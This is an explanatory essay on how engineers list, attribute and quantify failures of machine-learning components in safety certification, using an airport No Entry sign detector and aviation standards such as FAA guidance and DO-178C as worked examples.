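# Engineering judgement about how machine-learning components fail, and its limits in safety certification

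## What certification asks about failures, and where engineers must use judgement

In safety certification, a regulator, or an assessor working to a recognised standard, accepts that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft, railway signals and medical devices go through some form of it. The manufacturer has to show in advance how the system can fail, what each failure would do to people, and how often it may happen. Engineers developed the methods for showing this for mechanical and electrical parts and, later, for software that people write line by line.

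Some newer systems contain a learned component, which is a model trained on data together with the processing around it. One example is a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody wrote down the rule it uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so engineers cannot read the rule to find out where it fails. They fill much of this gap with engineering judgement, which is a conclusion that a qualified engineer draws from experience and partial evidence when no calculation or test settles the question. Certification has always relied on such judgement, but specialists disagree about how far it can do so for learned components, and especially about whether judgement can support a failure probability.

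### How a safety assessment runs

No system is perfectly safe, so an assessment needs a notion of acceptable risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. In commercial aviation, that level is very low. According to 2022 figures cited by the National Academies, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

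Aviation also has one of the most explicit procedures. For large aircraft, a central text is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that describes one acceptable way to meet the FAA's safety rule. Engineers start with the aircraft's functions, such as stopping on the ground, and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost each function or performed it wrongly. They call each harmful outcome a "failure condition", which other industries call a hazard.

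They then rate each condition by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. The rating sets the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of the hazardous event per flight, per hour or per demand. The FAA uses an average per flight hour, which is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. A minor condition may occur about once in a thousand flight hours, and a catastrophic one at most about once in a billion. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year for thirty years would log 90 million hours, so a condition at the catastrophic limit would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once.

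Engineers use a fault tree to turn an objective for the whole aircraft into targets for its parts. A fault tree is a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures into the probability of a hazardous event. The probabilities roughly add up when any one of several failures can cause the event, and they multiply when two failures must coincide, provided the failures are independent. In an FAA example, a hidden failure is present one time in a thousand and a second failure occurs once in a million flight hours, so the combination reaches the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can apply the same arithmetic from the top of the tree downwards to give each component a share of the permitted probability.

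In aviation, that arithmetic has applied only to hardware. Ganesh Pai, a NASA safety researcher, explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Developers instead work to a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously they must develop a component according to how severe its failure would be. The purpose is to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA recommends this approach for complex systems because their possible states are too many to test exhaustively, or cannot even all be listed.

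Severity also determines the assurance level. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann pairs the five severity classes with assurance levels from E (least demanding) to A (most demanding).

| Severity | Typical effect (FAA) | Average probability per flight hour (FAA) | Assurance level (Schumann) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
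| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |

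The FAA offers the number as a reference for minor conditions and does not require a calculation. A calculation is not enough for catastrophic conditions, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA treats any group of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

In the final step, verification, the applicant shows that the hardware meets its numerical targets and that the software was developed with the rigour required for its level. The evidence comes from design reviews, analyses, and tests on the ground, in flight or in a simulator. Throughout the process, the FAA wants numerical tools to complement judgement, not replace it. Other industries follow much the same order. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has "safety integrity levels" from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee adds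 monitoring in service to the list of steps.

### Random and systematic failures

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops or does the wrong thing. A failure mode is a distinct way a component can fail to do what is required. A relay, an electrically operated switch, has at least two failure modes: its contacts can stay open when they should close, or stay closed when they should open.

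A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time through a physical process such as wear, and can be described by a rate. For example, each time a relay switches, a small arc erodes its contacts, until they weld together. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a maker who has run ten thousand relays to destruction knows how many fail per million operations, and an engineer can put that rate into a fault tree. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, likewise distinguishes the single event, which nobody can predict with certainty, from the rate, which may be predictable.

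Now suppose that the program operating the relay divides some quantity by the number of passengers on board, and crashes when that number is zero. It will crash on every empty flight and on no other. Replacing the computer does not help, because the new one runs the same program. This is a systematic failure, which follows from a fault in specification, design or data and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Running a second copy of the program does not help either, because both copies crash together, whereas two relays in series will rarely weld in the same hour.

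IEC 61508 distinguishes random from systematic failures in a similar way. Morgan (2018) reproduces its wording in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Under that wording, a random hardware failure results from degradation of the hardware, while a systematic failure has a cause that only a change of design, manufacture or procedure can remove. Morgan considered the first definition incomplete and gave the example of stray photons altering a bit in memory. Such a failure occurs at an unpredictable time even though no hardware has degraded, which is a reason to define random failures by physical processes in general.

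A harder problem with the boundary is that the triggering conditions may occur by chance. If one flight in 500 carries no passengers, the faulty program crashes on one flight in 500, and someone who saw only the crash log might blame a worn part. People have long disagreed about whether engineers may treat that one in 500 as a failure rate for software, and trained models have revived the dispute.

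### Why a fixed network has an error percentage

Certification work has so far concentrated on models that finish learning before they enter service. After training, such a model is a fixed formula, which Pai calls static and deterministic. It always gives the same answer for the same image, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get it wrong every time.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from French industry and public research, describes learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic, in contrast to classical software. This is compatible with the finished formula containing no chance, because the two descriptions apply to different stages. Chance affects which training examples developers gather, since these are only a sample of everything the model might meet, and which new inputs the model later receives.

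Delseny and colleagues describe three reasons why a learned formula differs from the true relation between pictures and correct answers. The chosen family of formulas may not include one that matches the true relation. The training sample may favour a different member of the family from the one that is best overall. The search procedure may stop before it reaches the best formula for that sample. Machine-learning researchers call all of these gaps "errors", whereas safety engineers normally use the word for a mistake or fault that may lead to a failure.

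The percentage of errors depends on how often the difficult pictures occur. For example, a hypothetical sign detector might be right on every picture in clear weather, wrong on a quarter of pictures taken in rain, and wrong on every picture taken into a low sun. At an airport where 8 per cent of pictures show rain and 2 per cent a low sun, it errs on 4 per cent of pictures (a quarter of 8, plus 2). At an airport with 20 per cent rain and 10 per cent low sun, the same network errs on 15 per cent. The error rate is higher there because of the input distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use.

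A quoted error percentage is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs it refers to. Part of that description is the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work, such as certain airports in daylight without snow. But a list of permitted conditions does not specify how common each one is, so Pai considers a careful account of their frequencies a key requirement when engineers define the domain.

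### A system that looks for No Entry signs

A research example makes these matters concrete. At airports, No Entry signs mark places that a taxiing aircraft must keep out of, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in one direction or a road that crosses the aircraft's path. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, carried out a safety assessment for a system that detects the signs with a neural network, and Pai later adapted it. In Pai's version the system works as follows:

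1. A forward-facing video camera films the scene ahead of the aircraft.
2. Pre-processing turns the video signal into images of the same type as those used in training.
3. The detector, a deep neural network that developers trained on labelled pictures, reports for each image whether it shows a No Entry sign.
4. Post-processing takes a short run of these reports and confirms a sign only if enough of them are positive.
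5. The braking controller receives the confirmation and sends an alert to the flight warning system, which warns the crew.

The learned component consists of pre-processing, the detector and post-processing. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilots remain the main safeguard, because they look out for the signs themselves and slow down when they see one. The system is a backup for when something distracts them.

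### Where judgement enters

Someone has to decide how serious a missed warning would be. Dmitriev and colleagues rated it minor, which allows it about once in a thousand flight hours, and Pai kept the rating because the pilots are still watching. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which covers a closely related system, gives the same reason for rating failures minor when the system only assists. It also describes a version that can brake automatically in dangerous situations and another that feeds sign data to an autonomous aircraft. Schumann lists level D for the assistant, C for the braking version and A or B for the autonomous one, so a similar sign-reading network can fall anywhere from D to A. The minor rating assumes that a pilot will usually notice the sign. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to crew errors, and relies on specialists such as pilots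 and human-factors experts to review that assumption.

Engineers can disagree about the list of failure modes even in a system this small. The warning can sound when there is no sign, it can fail to sound when there is one, or the whole alerting function can be out of service. In Pai's reading, Dmitriev and colleagues treated the second failure as equivalent to the third. Pai considers this a mistake, because the network can miss a sign while all the equipment is running normally. His own analysis assumes that the scene contains nothing that could pass for a No Entry sign, and he acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the resulting requirements too optimistic. The FAA says that completeness at this stage requires experienced engineering judgement.

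Suppose the system misses a sign in heavy rain. Attribution means deciding what kind of cause lies behind the failure. Water may have damaged the camera, the training pictures may have included too little rain, or the requirements may never have mentioned heavy rain, in which case the developers built what the specification described. The National Academies committee adds other possible causes, including wrong labels in the training data and accidental patterns, as in a model that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. The choice matters because a hardware failure gets a rate and a place in the fault tree, while a mistake in conventional software gets neither. Pai puts the network's misses into the tree under a separate heading, "insufficient performance", and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

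Engineers must make more ordinary assumptions about the input distribution. The assessment that Pai summarises assumes that an average flight lasts four hours and that the aircraft meets two No Entry signs. Those figures would suit some airlines better than others. Engineers also have to estimate how many of the signs will be wet, faded, half hidden or lit from behind, and judge whether that estimate will still hold after ten years of new routes and rebuilt airports.

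The relay's failure probability comes from long records of similar relays. For the detector, engineers count misses on a set of test pictures. Pai points out that the true error rate stays unknown because nobody knows the input distribution exactly; the test gives only an estimate, and only if the pictures are representative. An engineer decides whether they are. If the tests are not enough to establish a probability, the engineer may have to supply one from experience or decline to give one.

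The final judgement is whether the evidence is sufficient. In many industries the applicant presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. There is no formula for deciding when the argument is complete. The FAA treats meeting its numerical guidelines as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It defines development assurance as work that gives an "adequate" level of confidence, and people at the authority decide what is adequate.

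### Does a model have failure modes and failure rates?

An engineer can list a model's failure modes and assign them probabilities only if the model has failure modes and failure rates. Whether it does was an open question in 2023 among the people drafting aviation guidance. Committees from the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, were writing joint guidance for aircraft products that contain trained models, and hoped regulators would accept it. On 16 August that year, Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, asked the System Safety mailing list whether a machine-learning model, and hence the component that contains it, has failure modes and failure rates.

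He said the topic was already controversial, with opinion divided just as it had been over conventional software. He also thought the European regulator's position was inconsistent, because it accepted both notions for trained models but, as he understood it, rejected them for software.

Three answers have emerged. The first is that a model's failures are systematic, like the crash on every empty flight, so engineers should use evidence about design and data to argue that they have dealt with the causes, and should not assign a failure rate. The second, which Pai himself developed in 2025 with a calculation for the runway-sign system, is that a model has a failure probability once engineers define that probability over the inputs they expect. The third is that assessors may use judgement to set a prior, which is the probability they give a claim before counting the test evidence, provided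 that testing then corrects it.

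## How engineers list failure modes and decide what caused a failure

All three answers depend on a list of the ways the component can go wrong, and on someone being able to decide what went wrong after a particular miss. Engineers usually draw up the list using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from one component and works up to the effects on the whole system. A fault tree starts from a failure of the whole system and works down to its possible causes.

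### Listing the failure modes of a component

Engineers begin the analysis by stating the component's function, because a failure mode is a departure from that function. For the runway-sign system, they could state that the component must confirm a No Entry sign early enough for the aircraft to stop in front of it. They need numbers for "early enough" to decide whether a confirmation after two seconds, for example, is a success or a failure. Pai keeps those of the original assessment: a top taxiing speed of about 15.4 metres per second, three seconds for the pilot to react, braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and detection from at most 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the confirmation.

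Requirements for road vehicles need the same precision. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too superficial as a requirement. Engineers would have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how much of the person can be hidden when the system must still detect them, and how many wrong results in a row it can tolerate.

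The engineer then goes through a set of prompts, each naming one way the function can go wrong. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study by GE engineers, uses only two: loss of the function and an undetected malfunction. A component that reports objects in images needs a more detailed set, with prompts such as reports that are missing, false, late, wrong in class or position, or unstable over time.

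For each prompt that applies, the engineer traces the wrong output through everything that receives it to its effect on the aircraft and the people on board, then rates that effect. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a sample row for a system that finds runways. The function is "provide runway detection", the failure mode is "runway not detected", the severity is major, and the required probability is 1 in 10,000 per approach.

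The runway-sign system's output passes through the confirmation step, where Pai requires at least six positive reports out of twelve. One wrong report therefore rarely has an effect, so each row has to describe what happens when enough wrong reports occur together.

| Prompt | What happens | Effect on the warning and the crew | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The component does not confirm a sign that is there | No warning; the aircraft enters the closed area if the pilots also overlook the sign | Minor |
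| False | The component confirms a sign that is not there | Needless warning; the crew may brake, and may trust the next warning less | Minor |
| Late | Confirmation takes longer than 1.2 seconds | The warning sounds, but too close to the sign for the aircraft to stop | Minor |
| Wrong class | The detector takes a No Entry sign for another sign, or the reverse | As for "missing" or "false" | Minor |
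| Wrong position | The detector finds the sign but marks the wrong part of the picture | None, because the warning does not use the position | No safety effect |
| Unstable over time | The number of positive reports hovers around six | The warning starts and stops, and the crew cannot tell whether to believe it | Minor |

The first two ratings come from Dmitriev and colleagues, and the other four extend their reasoning as an illustration. The ratings hold only for this design. In the two-network design of *Runway Sign Classifier*, a monitor compares the boxes that the networks draw around a sign and withholds the result if the overlap is less than 32 per cent of the boxes' combined area. A misplaced box would then suppress a correct detection, so a "wrong position" failure would cause the system to miss the sign.

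Engineers also have to justify each rating, and the worksheet that Paul and colleagues describe has a column for this. The justification may come from regulations, the aircraft's architecture, analysis or engineering judgement. If the same failure has different effects in different phases of flight, each phase gets its own row. Their example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. They rate both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, because either could make a safe landing impossible.

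For the network inside that system, they name two failure conditions, "robustness failure" and "out-of-distribution", and say that the list is not exhaustive. Both names give the reason for a failure rather than describe what the network does. In a robustness failure, noise or a slight tilt in the picture leads to a wrong steering correction. In the out-of-distribution case, a filter rejects a picture unlike the training data, so there is no correction. An engineer working with prompts would list these failures as "wrong value" and "missing" and record the reasons elsewhere. This separation is useful because prompts can cover the ways an output can be wrong fairly systematically, while there is no comparable procedure for the reasons. Even with prompts, experienced analysts may overlook failure modes or disagree about them.

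### Harm from an output that meets the requirement

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from failures, so it can miss an output that meets every requirement and still leads to harm. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, proposed a classification that includes such outputs. A hazard contribution mode is a way a component's output can put the whole system into a hazardous state, whether or not the component has failed. The classification has four modes, based on whether developers anticipated that kind of output from validating the model and whether the output was accurate or in error.

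Smith and colleagues illustrate the two expected modes with a lane-keeping system. In the "expected and accurate" mode, the system may correctly measure its distance to a lane marking that roadworks have made obsolete, and steer the car into the next lane. In the "expected with error" mode, the markings are normal, but the system may judge the lane edge to be farther away than it is because developers did not allow for errors from sensor placement.

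For "unexpected and accurate", they describe an unmanned aircraft that has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions. Banking left works well in many situations, but if another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, and an aircraft that banks left turns into the other's path. Their example of "unexpected with error" is a pedestrian detector with good average scores that misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background.

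The four modes depend on three limits that engineers can easily confuse: the limit for calling an output accurate, the limit that the requirement allows, and the limit beyond which the system becomes unsafe. Suppose a requirement allows an error of 40 centimetres in the distance to the lane edge, and developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 20. On a narrow road, an overestimate of 15 centimetres may be enough to put a wheel over the line. An overestimate of 18 centimetres would then be unsafe even though it is accurate and meets the requirement. An underestimate of 30 centimetres would be inaccurate but harmless.

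The runway-sign system could also cause a problem even when its output is correct. If it recognises a real No Entry sign that applies only to a neighbouring service road, the crew gets a warning that does not apply to them, and the version that brakes automatically could stop the aircraft on an open taxiway. An analyst working from the prompt "false" might not think of this, because the sign exists.

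The classification also affects the choice of remedy. Smith and colleagues expect developers to handle the two expected modes mainly by prevention, for example by including known hazardous conditions in the training data. For the unexpected modes, they rely more on measures that work during operation, such as a monitor that blocks unsafe outputs or a second, differently built component for comparison. They intend the modes for use alongside an FMEA and do not claim the four are complete. The unexpected modes are of limited use as a checklist, since an analyst who can write down a case has to some extent anticipated it, and they are more useful as a reason to fit monitors.

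### From a wrong output back to its cause

Neither method explains why the detector missed a particular sign. Burton's causal model addresses this by adapting an older distinction in dependability engineering, between a fault, the erroneous state that it produces, and the failure that people notice. For a trained model, the chain runs as follows:

1. Something in the development or the surroundings is the underlying cause, for example a gap in the training data.
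2. It leaves the model with an insufficiency, which is a lasting weakness such as poor performance on one kind of picture.
3. An input with particular features exposes the weakness. Burton calls these features a triggering condition.
4. The model produces an erroneous output.
5. Post-processing does not compensate for the error, and the system does something unsafe.

Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector has separate lines for different insufficiencies behind the same error, because the countermeasures differ. A plain list would have only one line for "pedestrian missed". If the model misses pedestrians because it is sensitive to small changes in the image, developers can train it on deliberately disturbed images. If it has not learned some kinds of scene, they need a better-balanced training set, and during operation the system can compare the camera's result with data from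 other sensors. For false detections caused by changes in conditions since training, the analysis lists no design-time measure and relies on recognising unfamiliar inputs during operation. Most measures come with a metric, such as the share of errors that a check during operation catches.

Burton leaves hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the model to existing safety standards. His chain covers a model that runs exactly as its developers built it but doesn't perform well enough.

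Engineers can observe the first and last links of this chain more easily than the middle one. They can count the dusk pictures in a training set and see that the system missed a sign, but they have to infer the insufficiency from a pattern of errors. Burton therefore says that establishing the causal links will take "qualitative engineering judgements" as well as measured correlations.

### A faded sign at dusk

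Suppose an aircraft taxies west at dusk towards a No Entry sign whose red has faded to pink. The detector reports the sign in five of the twelve pictures, one fewer than Pai's threshold, and no warning sounds. The pilots see the sign and stop. Engineers retrieve the recording and consider six possible causes.

| Possible cause | Check | Remedy | Where the miss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the lens | Inspect the lens; remove the glare from the pictures and replay them | Fit a hood or move the camera; replace a damaged lens | Detector's miss rate if the lens is sound, hardware failure rate if it is damaged |
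| No dusk pictures in training | Search the training set by time of day; retrain with dusk pictures and test again | Add dusk pictures, or restrict use to daylight | Detector's miss rate |
| Wrong labels | Have a second person label the faded signs afresh; retrain on the corrected set | Correct the labels and the instructions for labelling | Detector's miss rate |
| Requirement silent on faded signs | Read the requirement; restore the sign's colour in the pictures and replay them | Add the condition of signs to the requirement, the data and the tests | Detector's miss rate if faded signs belong to the operational design domain; otherwise open to dispute |
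| Threshold set too high | Recount the recorded reports with a threshold of five | Lower the threshold after checking the effect on false alarms | Miss rate of the whole component |
| Memory fault | Replay the same pictures on this unit and on another; compare the stored model with the master copy | Replace the unit, or use memory that corrects its own errors | Hardware failure rate |

The last column depends on Pai's view that a detector can have a miss rate. Engineers who regard a model's failures as systematic would keep a rate only for the damaged lens and the memory fault, and would treat the other causes as design faults to correct.

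Replaying the recording is the easiest check. Because the network is fixed, if a healthy unit also reports the sign five times, a memory fault isn't needed to explain the miss. If the healthy unit reports the sign twelve times, engineers would mainly suspect the original unit. They would still have to rule out a difference between the recording and the pictures the detector received, since video compression alone can alter a picture slightly.

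Inspecting the data is easier if developers have prepared for it. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, the developers tagged each data file to link it to the requirement it serves. Those requirements include pictures from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, including dusk, with set ranges for distance and camera position. They don't cover the condition of the sign, so a training set with no faded signs would comply, although one with no dusk pictures would not.

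Engineers have to judge whether such a gap in the requirements excludes the miss from the failure count. Pai argues that failures on unusual inputs generally stem from an inadequate definition of the operational design domain, and that engineers should include abnormal and extreme inputs when they estimate the failure probability. On that view, faded signs belong in the count because aircraft will meet them, even if the original requirement left them out.

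If wrong labels may have caused a failure, engineers need to check the labels in the test set as well as the training set. If the people who labelled the pictures skipped faded signs in the training set, they probably skipped them in the test set too. The detector's failures to find those signs would then not count as misses, and its measured miss rate would be too low.

Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at five positive reports out of twelve, so their version would have warned the crew. They placed the confirmation step in the braking controller, while Pai moved it into the learned component. His fault tree leaves out mistakes in conventional software, including those in the controller's logic. A badly chosen threshold could therefore add to the failure probability if the step is in the learned component but be left out if it is in the controller, even though the pictures, the reports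 and the missing warning would be identical.

Now suppose that the replay again gives five reports. When engineers remove the glare, it gives six. When they put the glare back and brighten the scene to look like mid-afternoon, it gives eight. When they return to the original light and restore the sign's colour, it gives nine. Any one of these changes would have produced the warning, and so would a threshold of five. It is true that the crew got no warning because of the glare, but it is also true that they got none because of the dusk, the fading or the threshold.

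Burton's chain helps explain why more than one of these causes can apply. Glare, low light and faded paint are triggering conditions. Missing dusk pictures and wrong labels are reasons the model handles those conditions badly. The threshold belongs to the post-processing. The omission in the requirement comes before all of these, because it determined which pictures the developers collected. The tests indicate that the memory fault is unlikely, but engineers cannot use them to single out one of the remaining causes, because the miss depended on several of them together.

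The engineers choose by asking which remedy would prevent the most future misses with acceptable drawbacks. Repainting the sign helps at one place, while lowering the threshold helps everywhere but may cause more false warnings. Retraining with dusk pictures and faded signs may help most, but it changes the detector's answers to other pictures, so the engineers have to repeat much of the testing. Two competent teams could weigh these benefits and drawbacks differently.

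The cause that engineers assign to a failure also affects the statistics. A team whose detector is close to its permitted miss rate has a reason to blame a miss on a damaged lens, because the miss may then not count against the detector. It would be safer to count every miss within the operational design domain before discussing its cause, so that the attribution affects only the choice of remedy.

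A plausible explanation of a failure still needs to be checked. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report from a research cooperative of aircraft manufacturers, suppliers and public agencies, retells a well-known story about a military model that seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The page that the report cites for the story calls it an urban legend.

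### What retraining and grouping can show

Retraining is the closest engineers come to testing a suspected gap in the data by experiment. Paul and colleagues report retraining results for the network in their runway-alignment study. The network estimates from a picture how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and at what angle it points. Other researchers had published the pictures and networks several years earlier. The pictures came from a flight simulator and showed one type of aircraft on one runway in morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. Each condition had its own network, and a fifth network used all the pictures.

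Each network then processed test pictures from every condition. The score is a loss that combines the squared errors in position and angle, and lower is better.

| Training pictures | Loss on afternoon tests | Loss on night tests |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only (44,879) | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only (45,118) | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions (179,327) | 3.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained only on afternoon pictures did about twenty times worse at night. Training on all conditions reduced the night loss from 68.9 to 15.7, which is good evidence that missing night pictures were a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Even after that training, the night loss was more than four times the afternoon loss, and a network trained only on night pictures did worse still. Night scenes may contain less information, or the researchers may have removed some of it when they reduced each picture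 to a grid of 8 by 16 values, but the results in the table are not enough to tell which.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the fifth network had night pictures and four times as many pictures in total as the afternoon network. A cleaner test would keep the total the same and replace a quarter of the afternoon pictures with night ones. Engineers would need to take the same care with the faded sign before concluding that the dusk pictures, rather than the larger total, had fixed the misses. Current detectors are far larger than these networks, so the effects may differ in size, although the method still applies.

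Engineers need a suspected cause before they can test it by retraining. When they have many misses and no suspected cause, they can first group the misses by the conditions in which they occurred. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine expert analysis with a search through recorded data. Their example is a self-parking car that has to detect pedestrians. They start with the hazard, a failure to detect an object, and use a fault tree and a diagram of the system's abilities to find conditions that could contribute to it, including rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed.

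They set initial limits for the conditions and then refine them with a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits data at the values that best separate one outcome from another. The algorithm uses records of simulated drives to produce rules for when the car is within its safe operating limits. Under one pair of rules, for certain values of fog and sun angle, the car is within the limits if its headlight reading is at most 60.48 lux and outside them if the reading is higher.

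Headlights reflecting off fog could explain why the rule links bright headlights to failures, even though more light should help a camera. The simulated drives with bright headlights may also have been harder in some other way, and a decision tree cannot show which explanation is right. Other rules in the same set conflict. For some settings of light, fog and sun angle, one rule places a car moving at 60 kilometres per hour in dry weather outside the limits, while another places it inside them. An engineer would have to resolve that conflict, and rerun the simulation with only the headlights changed, before using either result to explain a missed pedestrian.

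## The view that these failures are systematic and should be argued, not given a rate

When engineers investigate why the detector missed the faded sign at dusk, most of the causes they consider lie in its design or data and would produce the same miss whenever the same scene recurred. Specialists who regard such failures as systematic want an argument about the causes instead of a failure rate. They think a rate misdescribes the detector and can keep engineers from finding the fault.

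### What a failure rate leaves out

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) applies the distinction between random and systematic failures to AI. She argues that it is technically infeasible to measure the safety of software by treating its failures as random, as engineers do for hardware, and that trying to do so does not help them find the design faults behind the failures. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it appeared on a preprint server in June 2026.

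She considers trained models even less suited to hardware methods. Programmers decide what conventional software does, whereas the design of a model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin because its training data does not properly represent some groups of patients. A single error rate would combine these patients with those for whom the classifier works well, so a hospital could accept the figure without learning which patients are at risk.

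In a textbook chapter, *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner warns against treating model mistakes as chance events. His example is an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Even a second, separately trained model may add little protection, because models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

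Two very different detectors could have the same error rate. Suppose one person in 10,000 on the track uses a wheelchair. A detector that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else has an error rate of one in 10,000, and so does a detector that misses one person in 10,000 regardless of who it is. For a wheelchair user in front of the train, the chance of a miss is 100 per cent with the first detector and 0.01 per cent with the second.

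A rate can also improve while the detector stays the same. Suppose a team tests the runway-sign detector on 1,000 pictures of signs. It misses all 40 pictures of faded signs and finds the rest, so the miss rate is 4 per cent. If the team adds 3,000 pictures of freshly painted signs and the detector finds them all, the rate falls to 1 per cent. The team now meets a permitted rate of 2 per cent, although the detector is no better at finding faded signs. An engineer who treated the 40 misses as a design fault would have to explain them, and then correct the detector or exclude faded signs from its permitted use.

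These are good reasons not to rely on one average, but they do not prove that a failure frequency cannot exist. A fixed network's mistakes follow from its inputs, and the inputs that cause them still arrive with some frequency. Kästner advises designers to assume that any single prediction may be wrong, and not to expect to know how often mistakes will occur in future use. Counting mistakes in operation gives a more reliable figure than testing beforehand, but later mistakes may still differ in frequency or severity. The case against a rate depends mainly on whether engineers can know the frequency and whether it will last. Khlaaf also describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic. That fits a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, but not a fixed sign detector, and her argument does not depend on it.

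Khlaaf's rejection of hardware methods is broader than her argument supports. She considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems because engineers developed them on the assumption that failures are random. But engineers can use FMEA prompts such as "missing" or "late" without that assumption, and can fill in the worksheet without probabilities. Khlaaf's own method still ranks each hazard by severity and likelihood together. In an informal example, she rates a language model's biased output as "critical" and "occasional", with a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten, but she doesn't say how anyone would establish that likelihood.

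### Why airborne software has no failure rate

Aviation reached a similar position on conventional software long before it considered neural networks. According to Holloway's *Explicate ‘78* (2015), the current guidance for airborne software, DO-178C, came out in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. Compliance with the previous edition had been the main route to approval for commercial aircraft software for about two decades.

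Failure probabilities are left out because, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Developers can look for the errors instead.

For the program that crashes on every flight without passengers, a reviewer can check what the requirement specifies for zero passengers, a programmer can trace the division back to that requirement, and a tester can run the program with a zero. Correcting the division removes the failure. A figure of one crash in 500 flights would not have helped them find it, and would be out of date after the correction.

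Some other industries link rigour to probability more closely. Khlaaf explains that a safety integrity level represents a probability of failure on demand. Software developers still reach the level by applying stricter techniques rather than by measuring how often the program fails.

Aviation's record partly supports its approach. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the finished system against its safety requirements. Developers achieved this with fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, automated analysis of the program text, and testing. The accidents that did happen came from flaws in the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for instance, engineers had not dealt with the possibility that a single sensor, which measures the wing's angle to the airflow,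 would fail and give the flight-control software false readings.

A good record does not prove that the guidance produced it, because cautious designs, experienced manufacturers and trained pilots may also have contributed. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway point out how little anyone knows about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean.

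### What rigour can show when nobody wrote the behaviour down

DO-178C aims to ensure that software performs its intended function, so developers have to state that function in enough detail to check the program against it. They can state what the runway-sign system as a whole must do, but nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels make up a No Entry sign. The training pictures and their labels take the place of that part of the specification.

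This weakens the link between requirement and program. Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, point out that developers may be able to trace a requirement only to an entire neural network or to a broad set of training data. Some familiar tests also become less useful. Developers of conventional software measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. A single picture exercises almost all of the code that evaluates a typical neural network, so complete coverage is almost no evidence that the network can recognise faded signs.

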